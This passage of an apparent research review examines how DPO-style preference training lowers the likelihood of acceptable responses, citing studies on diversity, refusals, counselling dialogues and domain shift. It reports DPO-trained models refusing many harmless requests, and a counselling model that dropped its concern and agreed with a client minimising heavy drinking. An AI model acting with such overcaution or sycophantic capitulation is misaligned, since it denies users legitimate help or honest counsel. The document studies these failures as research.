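*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence against treating a fall in likelihood as damage. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models on UltraFeedback and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses once it reaches a target and adds a term that supports the chosen response. They tried six settings of each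 loss's main parameter and followed every run for up to one epoch.

The models were scored against GPT-3.5 Turbo on 433 prompts. A separate reward model rated both answers to each prompt, and the sigmoid of the difference in ratings gave a win probability.

A higher likelihood for the chosen responses did not reliably raise this win probability at either model size. A curve with one bend fitted the relation with about 25 per cent less error than a straight line, and the best results tended to come from the middle of the range rather than from the checkpoints that made chosen responses most likely and rejected ones least likely. Very large gaps between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected responses coincided with a falling win probability, especially under DPO and IPO after 1,000 training steps. Answer length does not explain the pattern, since its correlation with likelihood was weak and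 not statistically significant in either model.

Shi and colleagues also added a supervised term to DPO, the usual remedy for falling likelihood. Where the term barely changed the likelihood of chosen responses, it barely changed the win probability either. They conclude that the term regulates likelihood, and that likelihood can be too high as well as too low.

Factual questions were an exception, as models that kept the likelihood of chosen responses higher gave more accurate answers on two sets of trivia-style questions. The best likelihood therefore depends on the task, and a model tuned for open-ended conversation may lose some factual recall.

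Their explanation for the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood is diversity. Within each method, models with less likely chosen responses used a wider range of word sequences across their answers, and early in training this went with a higher win probability. Further diversity eventually did harm. To tell when that point has come, they propose two warning signs. One is a fall in the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens:

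$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is high when token probabilities are nearly equal and low when one token dominates. In a simplified case with two tokens, suppose the token from the chosen response starts at a probability of 0.90 and the alternative at 0.10. The entropy is 0.47 bits. As training lowers the chosen token to 0.50, entropy rises to 1 bit. If the chosen token then drops to 0.10, entropy returns to 0.47 bits, but the model now strongly favours the alternative. A rise followed by a fall therefore suggests that training has pushed tokens from good responses below their competitors. Under DPO and IPO, entropy and win probability often changed direction at the same point in training.

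The other warning sign is a fall in the total probability of the ten most likely tokens. This happened under the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising. The model increasingly picked tokens from outside the top ten, which makes its writing more random and can make it switch languages in the middle of an answer. Shi and colleagues suggest monitoring both signs and stopping training early if either appears.

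These signs help detect a change in the model, but entropy does not measure whether the newly favoured token is worse than the old one. The evidence that it is worse is the timing and a single reward model's scores on undisclosed prompts. Each setting also changes more than likelihood, so the study does not establish that lower likelihood itself improved the answers.

Other groups do not seem to have tested the two warning signs directly since then, but later work bears on the wider findings. The DPO-Shift experiments also found that making chosen responses more likely than they are under DPO does not necessarily improve a model's answers. But the Olmo 3 results cast doubt on the diversity explanation. On creative writing, a measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in one of the fully trained models, while the average difference in meaning between stories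 fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Shi and colleagues used a similar word-sequence measure, applied across prompts, so their more "diverse" models may have varied their wording more than their ideas.

### Whether the lost answers were good

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the outputs of Olmo 3 models still varied in meaning after each stage of training, averaged over 15 tasks. The two main lines of models are Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but on different data. The table gives the change in diversity at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

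| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Supervised fine-tuning, which has no rejected responses, removed more variety than DPO in both lines. DPO's effect was much larger in Instruct, where supervised fine-tuning had left more variety to lose. On a few mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased diversity. A loss of diversity after preference training is therefore weak evidence about rejected responses unless researchers also measure diversity just before DPO. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* includes this measurement for news summaries, where variety in meaning fell from 0.46 to 0.24 when DPO followed supervised training on forum posts.

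Some of the lost diversity consists of wrong answers, and removing those is an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of all outputs and of correct outputs alone on six tasks that a program can check. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, 83 per cent of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct outputs. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38 per cent remained. Most of the diversity lost on MBPP therefore came from removing errors, while most of the loss on IFEval was among answers that met the instructions.

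*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion by counting variety only among outputs that pass a quality check. In its simplest form, the measure is the number of distinct valid outputs divided by the number of samples. If a model writes 32 programs and 8 of them work, all distinct, it scores 0.25. If training raises the number that work to 24 but only 12 of those are distinct, the score rises to 0.375, even though half of the working programs are duplicates.

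They tested this on 108 open-ended programming tasks, sampling 32 programs for each. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned a value on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they returned the same values. On 100 creative-writing prompts, a GPT model judged both quality and similarity. Their comparison of supervised and DPO versions of Tulu models is particularly relevant because the two models in each pair come from the same family and differ mainly in the DPO stage.

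For stories, the DPO models had significantly more quality-adjusted variety than the supervised models, by about one standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.96). Without the adjustment for quality, they had significantly less variety. For programs, the gain from DPO was small and not statistically significant. When Shypula and colleagues analysed only valid programs, models trained on preferences, by DPO or reinforcement learning, produced more duplicates than supervised ones.

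Preference training can make it easier to get several different good answers while also making each good answer more likely to repeat another. The first effect may matter more to a user who samples a few times. Particular acceptable answers could still have disappeared, because the measure counts how many kinds of answer remain, not which ones. Merely running is also a low standard for an acceptable program.

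### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues regard likelihood displacement as often benign in general instruction-following, given DPO's success there. To look for harm, they studied the refusal of unsafe requests, where responses are easy to classify.

One experiment used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most of the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a judge model classified them as refusals or non-refusals. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the chosen response. Both responses were refusals for over 70 per cent of the prompts, so most of the rejected responses were also what the developers wanted the model to say.

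DPO cut Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent and Gemma's from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. The chosen refusals became less likely, and some prompts that had first produced two refusals now produced compliant responses.

This fall in the refusal rate is the clearest published case of over-penalisation in generated text. If a refusal is the only acceptable answer to an unsafe prompt, the refusal rate measures the total probability of acceptable answers, so other acceptable answers cannot have made up for the fall. The fall also matches the results of the one-token experiments with "No" and "Never".

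Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Training on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15 per cent gave similar results, but the refusal rate fell again when they kept more.

The filter works largely by removing near-ties. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, so the filter mostly kept pairs where the label reflected a real difference. Cutting the dataset to a twentieth of its size could by itself limit the damage, but it would not explain an increase in refusals. Training only on pairs with two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as training on the full dataset had. Training only on pairs with two non-refusals also lowered it, which is less surprising because the chosen response was then an answer to an unsafe request.

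Adding a supervised term on the chosen response also prevented the fall in refusals, though the filtered data raised refusals more. Training on human-labelled responses from many different models avoided the problem too, and made the chosen responses more likely. The harm therefore came from combining this loss with these pairs, and a developer could have avoided it while still using DPO.

### Safety training that increased needless refusals

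DPO can err in the opposite direction when trained on different pairs. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) fine-tuned eight open base models (7 to 12 billion parameters) on general instructions, then trained them on a safety dataset that pairs safe with unsafe responses. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a request for help making a harmless virus for teaching. The table averages their results over the eight models. A small language model scored helpfulness.

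| Test | Supervised only | DPO | IPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered unsafely, HarmBench (%) | 39.6 | 4.8 | 26.3 | 11.6 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest (%) | 4.2 | 25.3 | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Harmless requests refused, OR-Bench (%) | 1.9 | 31.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Helpfulness, AlpacaEval (1 to 5) | 4.31 | 3.93 | 4.30 | 4.37 |

Of these four methods, DPO protected best against harmful requests, but the models trained with it refused a quarter to a third of harmless ones. If most of the supervised models' answers to harmless requests were acceptable, DPO removed a substantial share of them. A safety score alone would not show this, since a model that refuses everything never answers unsafely.

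Suan, the method that Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, adds a penalty whenever either response moves away from its reference probability, in either direction:

$$L = \log\Big(1 + e^{-\tau}\,\frac{\pi^-}{\pi^+}\Big) + \beta\Big(\log\cosh\frac{\Delta^+}{2} + \log\cosh\frac{\Delta^-}{2}\Big)$$

Here $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are the changes in their log-probabilities relative to the reference model. With the researchers' settings of $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the weight of the preference term falls to 0.05 once the chosen response is about seven times as likely as the rejected one. This equals the penalty's maximum weight on a response, so beyond this point the penalty can counteract the preference term. Under DPO with a small $\beta$, the preference term stays strong for far longer.

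Cherednichenko and Klypa link DPO's failures to likelihood displacement. They show that DPO made the chosen responses much less likely in Gemma-2, while Suan largely avoided this. But of the eight models, Gemma-2 refused the fewest harmless requests after DPO, 13.6 per cent on XSTest and 11.1 per cent on OR-Bench. A model can also learn a general habit of refusing and apply it too widely, whether or not the chosen responses become less likely. They also weakened the comparison of methods by using published default settings for DPO and IPO but tuning Suan on tests that included XSTest and AlpacaEval.

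Their diversity results show that varied answers do not necessarily mean a model is working well. On NoveltyBench, which tests whether a model can give several different and useful answers, DPO models averaged 7.8 out of 10 for distinctness, compared with 6.7 for IPO, but only 1.8 for utility, compared with 3.9 for IPO.

### A counsellor that stopped pressing

A rejected response may also be bad in one respect and good in another. *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) studied this in motivational interviewing, a counselling style for helping people change habits such as heavy drinking. When a client defends the habit, the counsellor should acknowledge the client's view and still keep the subject of change open. A counsellor can fail by dropping the subject (capitulating) or by confronting the client with arguments and instructions.

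Chen, Shen and Tang built preference sets with the same chosen responses but different kinds of failure in the rejected responses, which they drew from the models' own output. A judge model then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's on 142 new exchanges, once for persistence towards the client's goal and once for attunement (respect for the client's position). The table gives win rates after training against confrontation, averaged over three runs. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change.

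| Model | Confrontational replies before training (%) | Goal persistence, win rate (%) | Attunement, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35 | 40 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60 | 39 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 38 | 55 |

Goal persistence fell in all nine runs, while attunement improved clearly in only two of the three models. In one exchange, a client played down drinking five or six beers in an evening. The original Qwen3 model replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about it. The trained model agreed with the client and dropped the concern. Chen, Shen and Tang argue that sentences that push a client often also keep the conversation on its goal, so penalising the pushing also removes legitimate persistence.

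Changing only the rejected responses changed the outcome. When Qwen3 trained against capitulation instead of confrontation, both win rates stayed close to 50 per cent, probably because the model rarely capitulated in the first place. With a weaker tie to the reference model ($\beta = 0.05$), penalising confrontation lowered the win rate for goal persistence further, to 26 per cent, and raised the win rate for attunement to 73 per cent.

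When the rejected responses were scripted failures written by another model, Qwen3 learned to rank about 80 per cent of the training pairs correctly, but its replies did not change. Its accuracy improved because training lowered the probability of texts it would not have written anyway.

The study also tested whether the loss of persistence came from the goal of attunement or from the training method. An instruction in the prompt raised attunement to 81 per cent and left persistence at 45 per cent, a statistically insignificant loss. Chen, Shen and Tang conclude that preference optimisation causes the loss, not attunement itself. But in their supervised control, training on the chosen responses alone lowered the win rate for persistence to 35 per cent, below the 40 per cent for DPO. Imitating the chosen responses can therefore reduce persistence, as can penalising confrontation.

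It is also unclear whether fewer of the trained models' replies were acceptable. The original Qwen3 model scored 2.92 out of 3 for goal persistence, and the trained versions' absolute scores did not differ significantly from that. The judge could tell which of two replies was more persistent even when both met the standard for a good reply.

### Few people have judged the answers

Few studies appear to ask people whether they would accept a model's sampled answers before and after preference training. Shi and colleagues relied on a reward model, Karouzos and colleagues on a GPT model and automatic checks, and the refusal studies on automatic judges. The counselling study involved people only to check its judge.

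Three coders, each with two years of counselling training, scored a sample of replies without knowing which model had written them. They agreed only weakly on goal persistence, with an average weighted kappa of 0.13, compared with 0.42 for attunement (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). One coder tended to count any pressure on the client as persistence. Still, when the majority reached a decision, it agreed with the judge about which of two replies was more persistent in 76 per cent of cases, and about which was more attuned in 71 per cent.

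These coders rated particular qualities and did not say whether they would accept an answer. Their disagreement suggests that a study of acceptance would need several raters for each answer and a clear description of the task. If people accept 80 per cent of a model's answers before training, researchers would also need about 1,100 independent answers from each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall to 75 per cent at the usual significance level.

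## Results when training and test preference data differ

Many of the falls in probability described so far were measured on training prompts. They matter more if they also occur on new data, because users ask other questions. Test data can contain new prompts from the same source, responses written by other models, a different subject, or the preferences of different people. On new prompts from the same source, researchers have seen falls in likelihood and refusals like those on training prompts. For the larger differences, they have mostly measured preference accuracy or win rate, and neither measures whether acceptable responses became less likely.

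### New prompts from the same source

Likelihood displacement also occurs on pairs the model was not trained on. Yang and colleagues, who developed DPO-Shift, used the test split of UltraFeedback to compare Llama-3-8B before and after ordinary DPO. The average log-probability fell for both the chosen and the rejected responses.

This fall in the probability of held-out chosen responses bears more directly on over-penalisation than a fall on training pairs, because the held-out responses were not in the training data. No update directly raised or lowered their probability, so the fall must be a side effect of training on other prompts. GPT-4 rated each one above at least one alternative, so many are probably acceptable. But each is only one wording of an answer, and other good wordings may have gained the probability it lost.

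Yang and colleagues attribute displacement partly to the similarity of the two responses in a pair. In one of their examples from UltraFeedback, both responses are the single word "Female", so the two gradients cancel and the pair has no effect under DPO. In another, the chosen response names Dan as the protagonist and the rejected one, "Dan got coke out of the cooler", is also correct, so training penalises an acceptable answer. Similarity within a held-out pair cannot explain a fall in probability on that pair, because the model is not trained on it. The fall must come from a resemblance between held-out and training responses, or from a general movement of probability towards the model's top predictions.

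It is less clear how much probability paraphrases of good answers lose on new prompts. Ren and Sutherland's main results are for training prompts. They also ran a version of their tracking experiment with test prompts, but only as an ablation.

The evidence on generated text comes from the refusal study, in which Razin and colleagues held back 15 per cent of their unsafe prompts. The refusal rate fell about as much on these as on the training prompts. When both responses in a pair were refusals, or both were non-refusals, a reward model normally picked the preferred one. Results were similar when the researchers picked it at random, so the failure does not depend on the reward model. The drop on held-out prompts rules out memorisation of particular prompts as the cause, but all the prompts came from one benchmark, so refusals might still hold up on other kinds of unsafe request.

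### Responses from other models

A DPO model can be much worse at ranking responses from unfamiliar sources. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports a test on Plasma Plan, a dataset of everyday tasks, such as going to see a film, with human-written plans for them. The researchers paired each human plan with one from Google's PaLM 2-L model and asked an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L which was better. They trained a smaller PaLM 2 model on about 60,000 of these pairs.

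On held-out pairs of the same kind as the training pairs, the sign of the DPO margin agreed with the label 94.0 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to 61.6 per cent when GPT-4 plans replaced the human ones and to 66.3 per cent with GPT-3.5 plans, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The large drop has two plausible explanations. Every training pair compared a plan written by a person with one written by PaLM 2-L, so if the labels usually favoured one source, the model could have learned to recognise who wrote a plan instead of which plan was better. Plans from two language models may also be closer in quality, which would make the labels less reliable. A model produced all the labels, and no person checked whether the plans would work.

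The drop in accuracy does not show that good plans became less likely, because the margin does not show whether either plan's probability rose or fell.

Nor does better classification of unfamiliar pairs mean better outputs. The researchers compared DPO with two losses that use a soft label $\hat p$, the estimated probability that the chosen response is better. PaLM 2-L supplied these estimates too. Conservative DPO mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label, and geometric DPO shrinks the margin of uncertain pairs:

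$$L_{\text{cons}} = -\hat p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-\hat p)\log\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad L_{\text{geo}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(2\hat p-1)\,m\big)$$

At the start of training, where $m = 0$, conservative DPO and geometric DPO both increase the margin with a weight of $\hat p - 0.5$. For a near-tie with $\hat p = 0.55$, that is a tenth of the ordinary DPO weight. Conservative DPO stops increasing the margin once $\sigma(\beta m)$ equals $\hat p$, which for this pair happens at $\beta m = 0.2$. Geometric DPO keeps increasing it, but with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows.

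Conservative DPO had the highest average classification accuracy across the three kinds of pairs. The next table gives the share of 861 Plasma Plan test prompts on which the instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L preferred the trained model's plan to one by PaLM 2-L or GPT-4.

| Training | Win rate against PaLM 2-L (%) | Win rate against GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 47.7 | 24.5 |
| Conservative DPO | 76.0 | 35.7 |
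| DPO | 83.2 | 66.2 |
| Geometric DPO | 85.5 | 72.4 |

The best classifier generated the worst text of the three preference-trained models. The researchers attribute this to the models picking the most likely token at each step. A loss that accurately fits modest preferences changes the model only slightly, so a mediocre plan that was the most likely before training may remain so. They reproduced the effect in a simulation with 100 possible actions, where conservative DPO matched the data well but left the highest probability on a low-reward action.

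On the same task, DPO lowered the log-probability of both chosen and rejected plans relative to the reference model and ranked other models' plans poorly, yet its own plans improved greatly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* argues that lowering the likelihood of both responses need not matter in open-ended tasks, and may even help by moving the model towards better text outside the dataset. It makes an exception for mathematics and code.

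### From Reddit posts to news articles

The most complete comparison across domains is *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, by the team that measured diversity in Olmo 3. In the main experiment, the researchers trained models on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They used OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to compare each output with a human-written summary. The table gives win rates for Llama-3.1-8B, starting from the base model. The gap is the Reddit win rate minus the news win rate.

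| Training, all on Reddit data | Reddit (%) | News (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| Supervised only | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| Supervised, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 |
| Supervised, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |

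Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO on Reddit pairs raised the win rate by 30 points on Reddit and 22 points on news. The researchers describe the resulting increase of about 8 points in the gap between the two as over-specialisation to the source domain. On this evidence, however, DPO made news summaries better on average.

GRPO's gap was small because it gained much less than DPO on Reddit, where its win rate was 27 points lower. Its news win rate was level with DPO's, so the small gap does not show better transfer. KTO scored below DPO on both kinds of text and had almost as wide a gap. The researchers attribute GRPO's balance to training on fresh samples instead of repeatedly using a fixed set of Reddit preferences. They attribute PPO's reversed gap partly to unstable training that erased what the model had learned about Reddit.

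A gap between domains also depends on the baselines. The judge compared Reddit outputs with Reddit users' summaries and news outputs with editorial summaries, and the base model had a 29-point gap before any training.

The supervised stage also had a strong influence. After DPO on the same Reddit pairs, Llama's news win rate was 56.8 per cent when supervised training used news alone and 65.6 per cent when it used news followed by Reddit. Even without DPO, the order of supervised training affected the news win rate, which was 56.4 per cent with news first and 35.2 per cent with Reddit first. Researchers who compare a single DPO run with its source-domain score could easily blame DPO for a weakness that an earlier stage produced.

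Penalising Reddit summaries in DPO reduced the variety in meaning of news summaries in one model but not in another. After supervised training on Reddit, DPO halved variety to 0.24, as mentioned earlier. From the same starting point, KTO left it at 0.41 and GRPO at 0.35. When the supervised stage used news instead, variety was 0.30 both before and after DPO on the same Reddit pairs.

### From engineers to cooks, and from cybercrime to violence

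The same researchers also trained models on preferences from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested them on another, AskCulinary. The gap was close to zero for most methods. But the judge compared answers only on helpfulness, so the researchers added a second judge that also checked whether an answer suited a cooking forum.

A question about roasting a turkey illustrates what this judge was looking for. The user asked what the vegetables under the bird are for, and the DPO model trained on engineers' answers explained how they manage fat, smoke and fire, whereas a cook might have mentioned gravy and stock. With the second judge, this model's win rate fell from 61.5 to 57.6 per cent. The model with only supervised training on engineers' answers also fell, from 60.1 to 57.1 per cent, so most of the drop did not come from the preference stage. The researchers did not ask anyone whether such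 answers were acceptable, and opinions on that would depend on the person. Their human raters compared answers for helpfulness and agreed with the ordinary judge on 62 to 80 per cent of pairs.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained on preference data about cybercrime and tested on requests about violence and physical harm. They measured the share of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. For the Olmo 3 model without a supervised stage, this share rose from 48.2 per cent before training to 58.1 per cent after DPO and 76.5 per cent after KTO.

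### When the reference answer becomes the rejected one

To improve transfer, the researchers also built training pairs for the target domain without collecting preferences, a method they call pseudo-labelling. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote three summaries of each news article. Each became a chosen response, and the human-written summary that came with the article became the rejected one.

Nobody rated the human summaries before labelling them as rejected. The researchers did have GPT-5-nano compare the two responses in 200 pairs per domain, and it preferred Llama's in 96.5 per cent of the news pairs. That supports ranking Llama's summaries above the human ones, but a summary can lose such a comparison and still be acceptable. Many of the human summaries probably are acceptable, since news organisations published them for their readers.

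Pseudo-labelling thus tests what happens when training penalises many plausibly good answers. The news pairs and test articles come from the same collection, so the domain does not change. The table gives news win rates for Llama-3.1-8B after training on all the pairs or a tenth of them. Each preference method started from the supervised model.

| Training on pseudo-labelled news | All pairs (%) | A tenth of the pairs (%) |
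|---|---|---|
| Supervised, chosen responses only | 83.37 | 83.68 |
| DPO | 78.50 | 77.08 |
| KTO | 83.01 | 84.38 |
| ORPO | 82.38 | 82.58 |

DPO lowered the win rate by 4.9 points when trained on all the pairs and by 6.6 when trained on a tenth of them, while KTO and ORPO stayed close to the supervised score. This is consistent with DPO penalising the human summaries too heavily. But DPO's learning rate was twelve times as high as KTO's, so the two methods did not push the model equally hard. On Olmo 3, DPO did not lower the win rate, which was 70.5 per cent after supervised training and 72.3 per cent after DPO. The baseline also makes the results harder to interpret, because the judge compared each output with a human summary of the kind that training had rejected.

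On news, the measure of variety in meaning fell sharply after DPO, from 0.46 in the model with only supervised training on Reddit to 0.07. About 10 per cent of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries followed a template that opens with "The article discusses", close to the rate for the Llama model that wrote the chosen responses. About 0.2 per cent of human summaries did. The judge did not penalise this sameness because it evaluated each summary separately.

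Rejecting the human summaries cannot be the main cause of the low variety, because supervised training on the chosen summaries alone, which only imitates a single teacher, produced the same value of 0.07. The comparison does not show how DPO would affect a more varied model, because the model already had very little variety when DPO began. GRPO and PPO kept more variety, with values of 0.25 and 0.22.

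The safety results are more worrying. After supervised training on pseudo-labelled responses to violent requests, Olmo 3 gave unflagged responses to 95.6 per cent of such requests. DPO on the same data cut this to 63.1 per cent, and on cybercrime requests the share fell from 99.8 to 74.5 per cent. Olmo stayed above 95 per cent with KTO and ORPO, as did Llama with DPO. If a flagged response is never acceptable, at most 63.1 per cent of the DPO model's answers to violent requests were acceptable.

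That resembles the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues found, and may have a similar cause. The rejected responses came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of answers to harmful requests, and some of them may have been safe. The researchers did not track likelihoods, so this explanation is a guess. The score fell in both domains, including the one that supplied the training data, so a failure of transfer does not explain the result.

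### Raters with other preferences

People in one group often disagree, and a model trained on their pooled comparisons may serve only the majority. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, studied this with survey questions on global issues. They used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions and possible answers into short dialogues. For the United States, Pakistan and South Africa, they sampled chosen responses in proportion to how many people in each country had expressed each opinion, and drew rejected responses at random from the other opinions. They trained two small models, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B.

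During DPO, the margin rose on test pairs whose chosen response expressed the most common opinion, but it was negative and kept falling on pairs whose chosen response expressed the least common one. Yao and colleagues explain that when the data contain both rankings of the same two responses, their losses oppose each other and the model learns the more frequent ranking.

For any two responses, the margin of one over the other is the negative of the reverse margin, so a model cannot raise both. A negative margin for the minority is therefore not a malfunction in itself, but its size matters. If the supervised model already expresses two opinions in the proportions in which people hold them, a model that represents the group should leave their ratio unchanged, with a margin of zero. But at $\beta = 0.1$, as in the earlier calculation, the DPO optimum for a four-to-one preference multiplies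 that ratio by about a million, and the minority opinion almost disappears.

Yao and colleagues measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between the opinions a model expressed and those of a country, where 0 means identical distributions. After supervised fine-tuning, the average distance was between 0.12 and 0.30 across the six combinations of model and country. After DPO, it was larger for every combination, between 0.33 and 0.48.

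In one example, the survey question was how well the European Union had responded to climate change. Of the respondents, 56 per cent thought it had done a somewhat good job and 8 per cent a very bad one. The DPO version of GPT-2 Large answered "About right", which was not one of the options.

Yao and colleagues' remedy, group distributional preference optimisation, makes the model state an opinion and then write a response that expresses it. One part of the loss fits the stated opinions to the group's distribution. The other applies DPO to responses given a stated opinion, so a rejected response is treated as a worse expression of that opinion, not as a worse answer to the question. With this method, the minority margins rose along with the majority ones, and the distance fell to between 0.07 and 0.19. Training with the DPO part alone did little to match the distribution.

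These results come closer than a drop in accuracy does to showing a loss of acceptable responses, because they measure which opinions the model expresses. Whether the loss counts as over-penalisation depends on who is judging, since an answer with the common opinion may be a good replacement for someone in the majority but not for someone in the minority. The experiment also does not involve a shift between training and test data, since both follow the same country's opinions. Testing on new raters would mean training a model on one country's preferences and evaluating it with another's.

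Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, simulated such a change of raters. They used a blend of two reward functions to label pairs built from a public dataset of texts about emotions, and changed the blend between training and testing. Preference accuracy under DPO fell from 86.9 to 82.9 per cent in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 88.8 to 86.9 per cent in a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. Most of what the models had learned about preferences therefore carried over, although the experiment used formulas as raters and measured how well the models classified pairs.

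### Training for a range of conditions

Distributionally robust methods minimise the worst loss over a set of distributions close to the training data, rather than the average loss on the training data. WDPO and KLDPO vary the preference data as a whole, while group robust preference optimisation (a different method from the GRPO of *DeepSeekMath*) varies the weight of each group of users. Two other methods, rDPO and Dr.DPO, guard against wrong labels or noisy data.

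Jian and Yang's method, TPO, combines three kinds of protection. It gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, trains on slightly perturbed versions of the prompts' internal representations, and assumes that a fraction $\rho$ of the preference labels may be reversed. They tested it with different mixes of groups, with synonyms substituted in the prompts, and with the changed reward functions. The table gives average preference accuracy for the Qwen model.

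| Test data | DPO | Dr.DPO | WDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 86.87 | 84.81 | 84.87 | 86.95 |
| Different mix of groups | 81.80 | 81.65 | 82.72 | 84.61 |
| Reworded prompts | 83.17 | 82.75 | 85.08 | 85.47 |
| Different preferences | 82.93 | 82.24 | 84.01 | 85.44 |
| All three changes | 82.60 | 81.27 | 84.21 | 85.25 |

TPO lost 1.7 points when all three conditions changed, compared with 4.3 for DPO. On the Llama model, DPO never lost more than 1.9 points, which left less room for improvement. WDPO and Dr.DPO scored below ordinary DPO on that model in every row of the results table, so a loss function designed for robustness does not reliably improve accuracy when training and test data differ.

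The part of TPO that deals with reversed labels is the most relevant to over-penalisation, because it limits the margin. It adds a penalty of $\rho d$ when the scaled margin $d = \beta m$ is positive. Since $-\log\sigma(-d) = d - \log\sigma(d)$, the result can be rewritten as

$$-\log\sigma(d) + \rho d \;=\; -(1-\rho)\log\sigma(d) - \rho\log\sigma(-d)$$

which is conservative DPO with a soft label of $1-\rho$. The loss is lowest at $d = \log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, a finite value, whereas ordinary DPO has no finite optimum for a single labelled pair. The limit is generous, however. With $\rho = 0.05$ it is 2.94, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that still allows the ratio between the two responses to change by a factor of about six trillion. An acceptable rejected response can all but vanish long before the penalty stops it.

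Like the DPO loss, this one depends only on the margin, so it has the same value for outcomes one and two in the four-response example. The other two parts of TPO change which pairs and prompt representations enter the loss, but they do not constrain the probability of the chosen response either.

Jian and Yang also trained larger Llama models on the models' own outputs and tested their generated answers on standard benchmarks. On the instruction-following test IFEval, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.4 per cent with DPO and 79.6 with TPO at $\rho = 0.005$. It scored 77.6 with TPO's limit on the margin switched off ($\rho = 0$), so about half of the gain came from other parts of the method. Scores on most other benchmarks hardly changed. Jian and Yang also reversed a share of the training labels and tested on correct ones. Accuracy fell under every method as more labels were reversed.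 rDPO held up best when the reversals were random, and TPO did best when an adversary reversed many of the clearest pairs. These tests measure how well a model recovers the intended preferences, but they don't show what happens to good responses that were rejected in their pairs.

### Why poor transfer is not enough

A model over-penalises acceptable responses in a new domain only if training makes it produce them less often there. Testing for this requires comparing the model before and after training in the same domain. A gap between two domains measures something else and can change in the opposite direction.

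Suppose 70 per cent of a model's answers on Reddit posts and 50 per cent of its answers on news are acceptable. If training raises these shares to 95 and 65 per cent, the gap between them grows from 20 to 30 points, even though acceptable answers are more common in both domains. If training instead lowers the shares to 60 and 45 per cent, the gap shrinks to 15 points, even though the model has become worse in both domains.

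Even a real fall in performance in the new domain could have causes other than over-penalisation of acceptable responses. The model may have learned to imitate chosen responses whose style suits only the old domain, as the engineering answers to cooking questions suggest. It may have forgotten facts or formats that the new domain requires, or learned to recognise the writers of the training responses. The first two can also happen in supervised fine-tuning, so a comparison with DPO needs a supervised control trained on the same chosen responses.

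### Following accepted answers across a shift

None of these studies tracked human-accepted responses across a change of domain or raters. To do this, researchers would collect answers to prompts from both a source and a target domain before any preference training. The answers would come from people, several models and the starting model. Several raters would then say whether they accept each answer, and researchers would track the accepted ones as a fixed set.

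The researchers would then train one copy of the model with DPO on source-domain pairs and another with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. As in the ablation proposed earlier, they would train a third copy with DPO on the same chosen responses, but with rejected responses that the raters had found unacceptable. At intervals, they would measure the log-probability of every accepted answer in both domains. If it fell only in the first copy, whose rejected responses included acceptable ones, this would show that rejecting acceptable responses had caused the fall.

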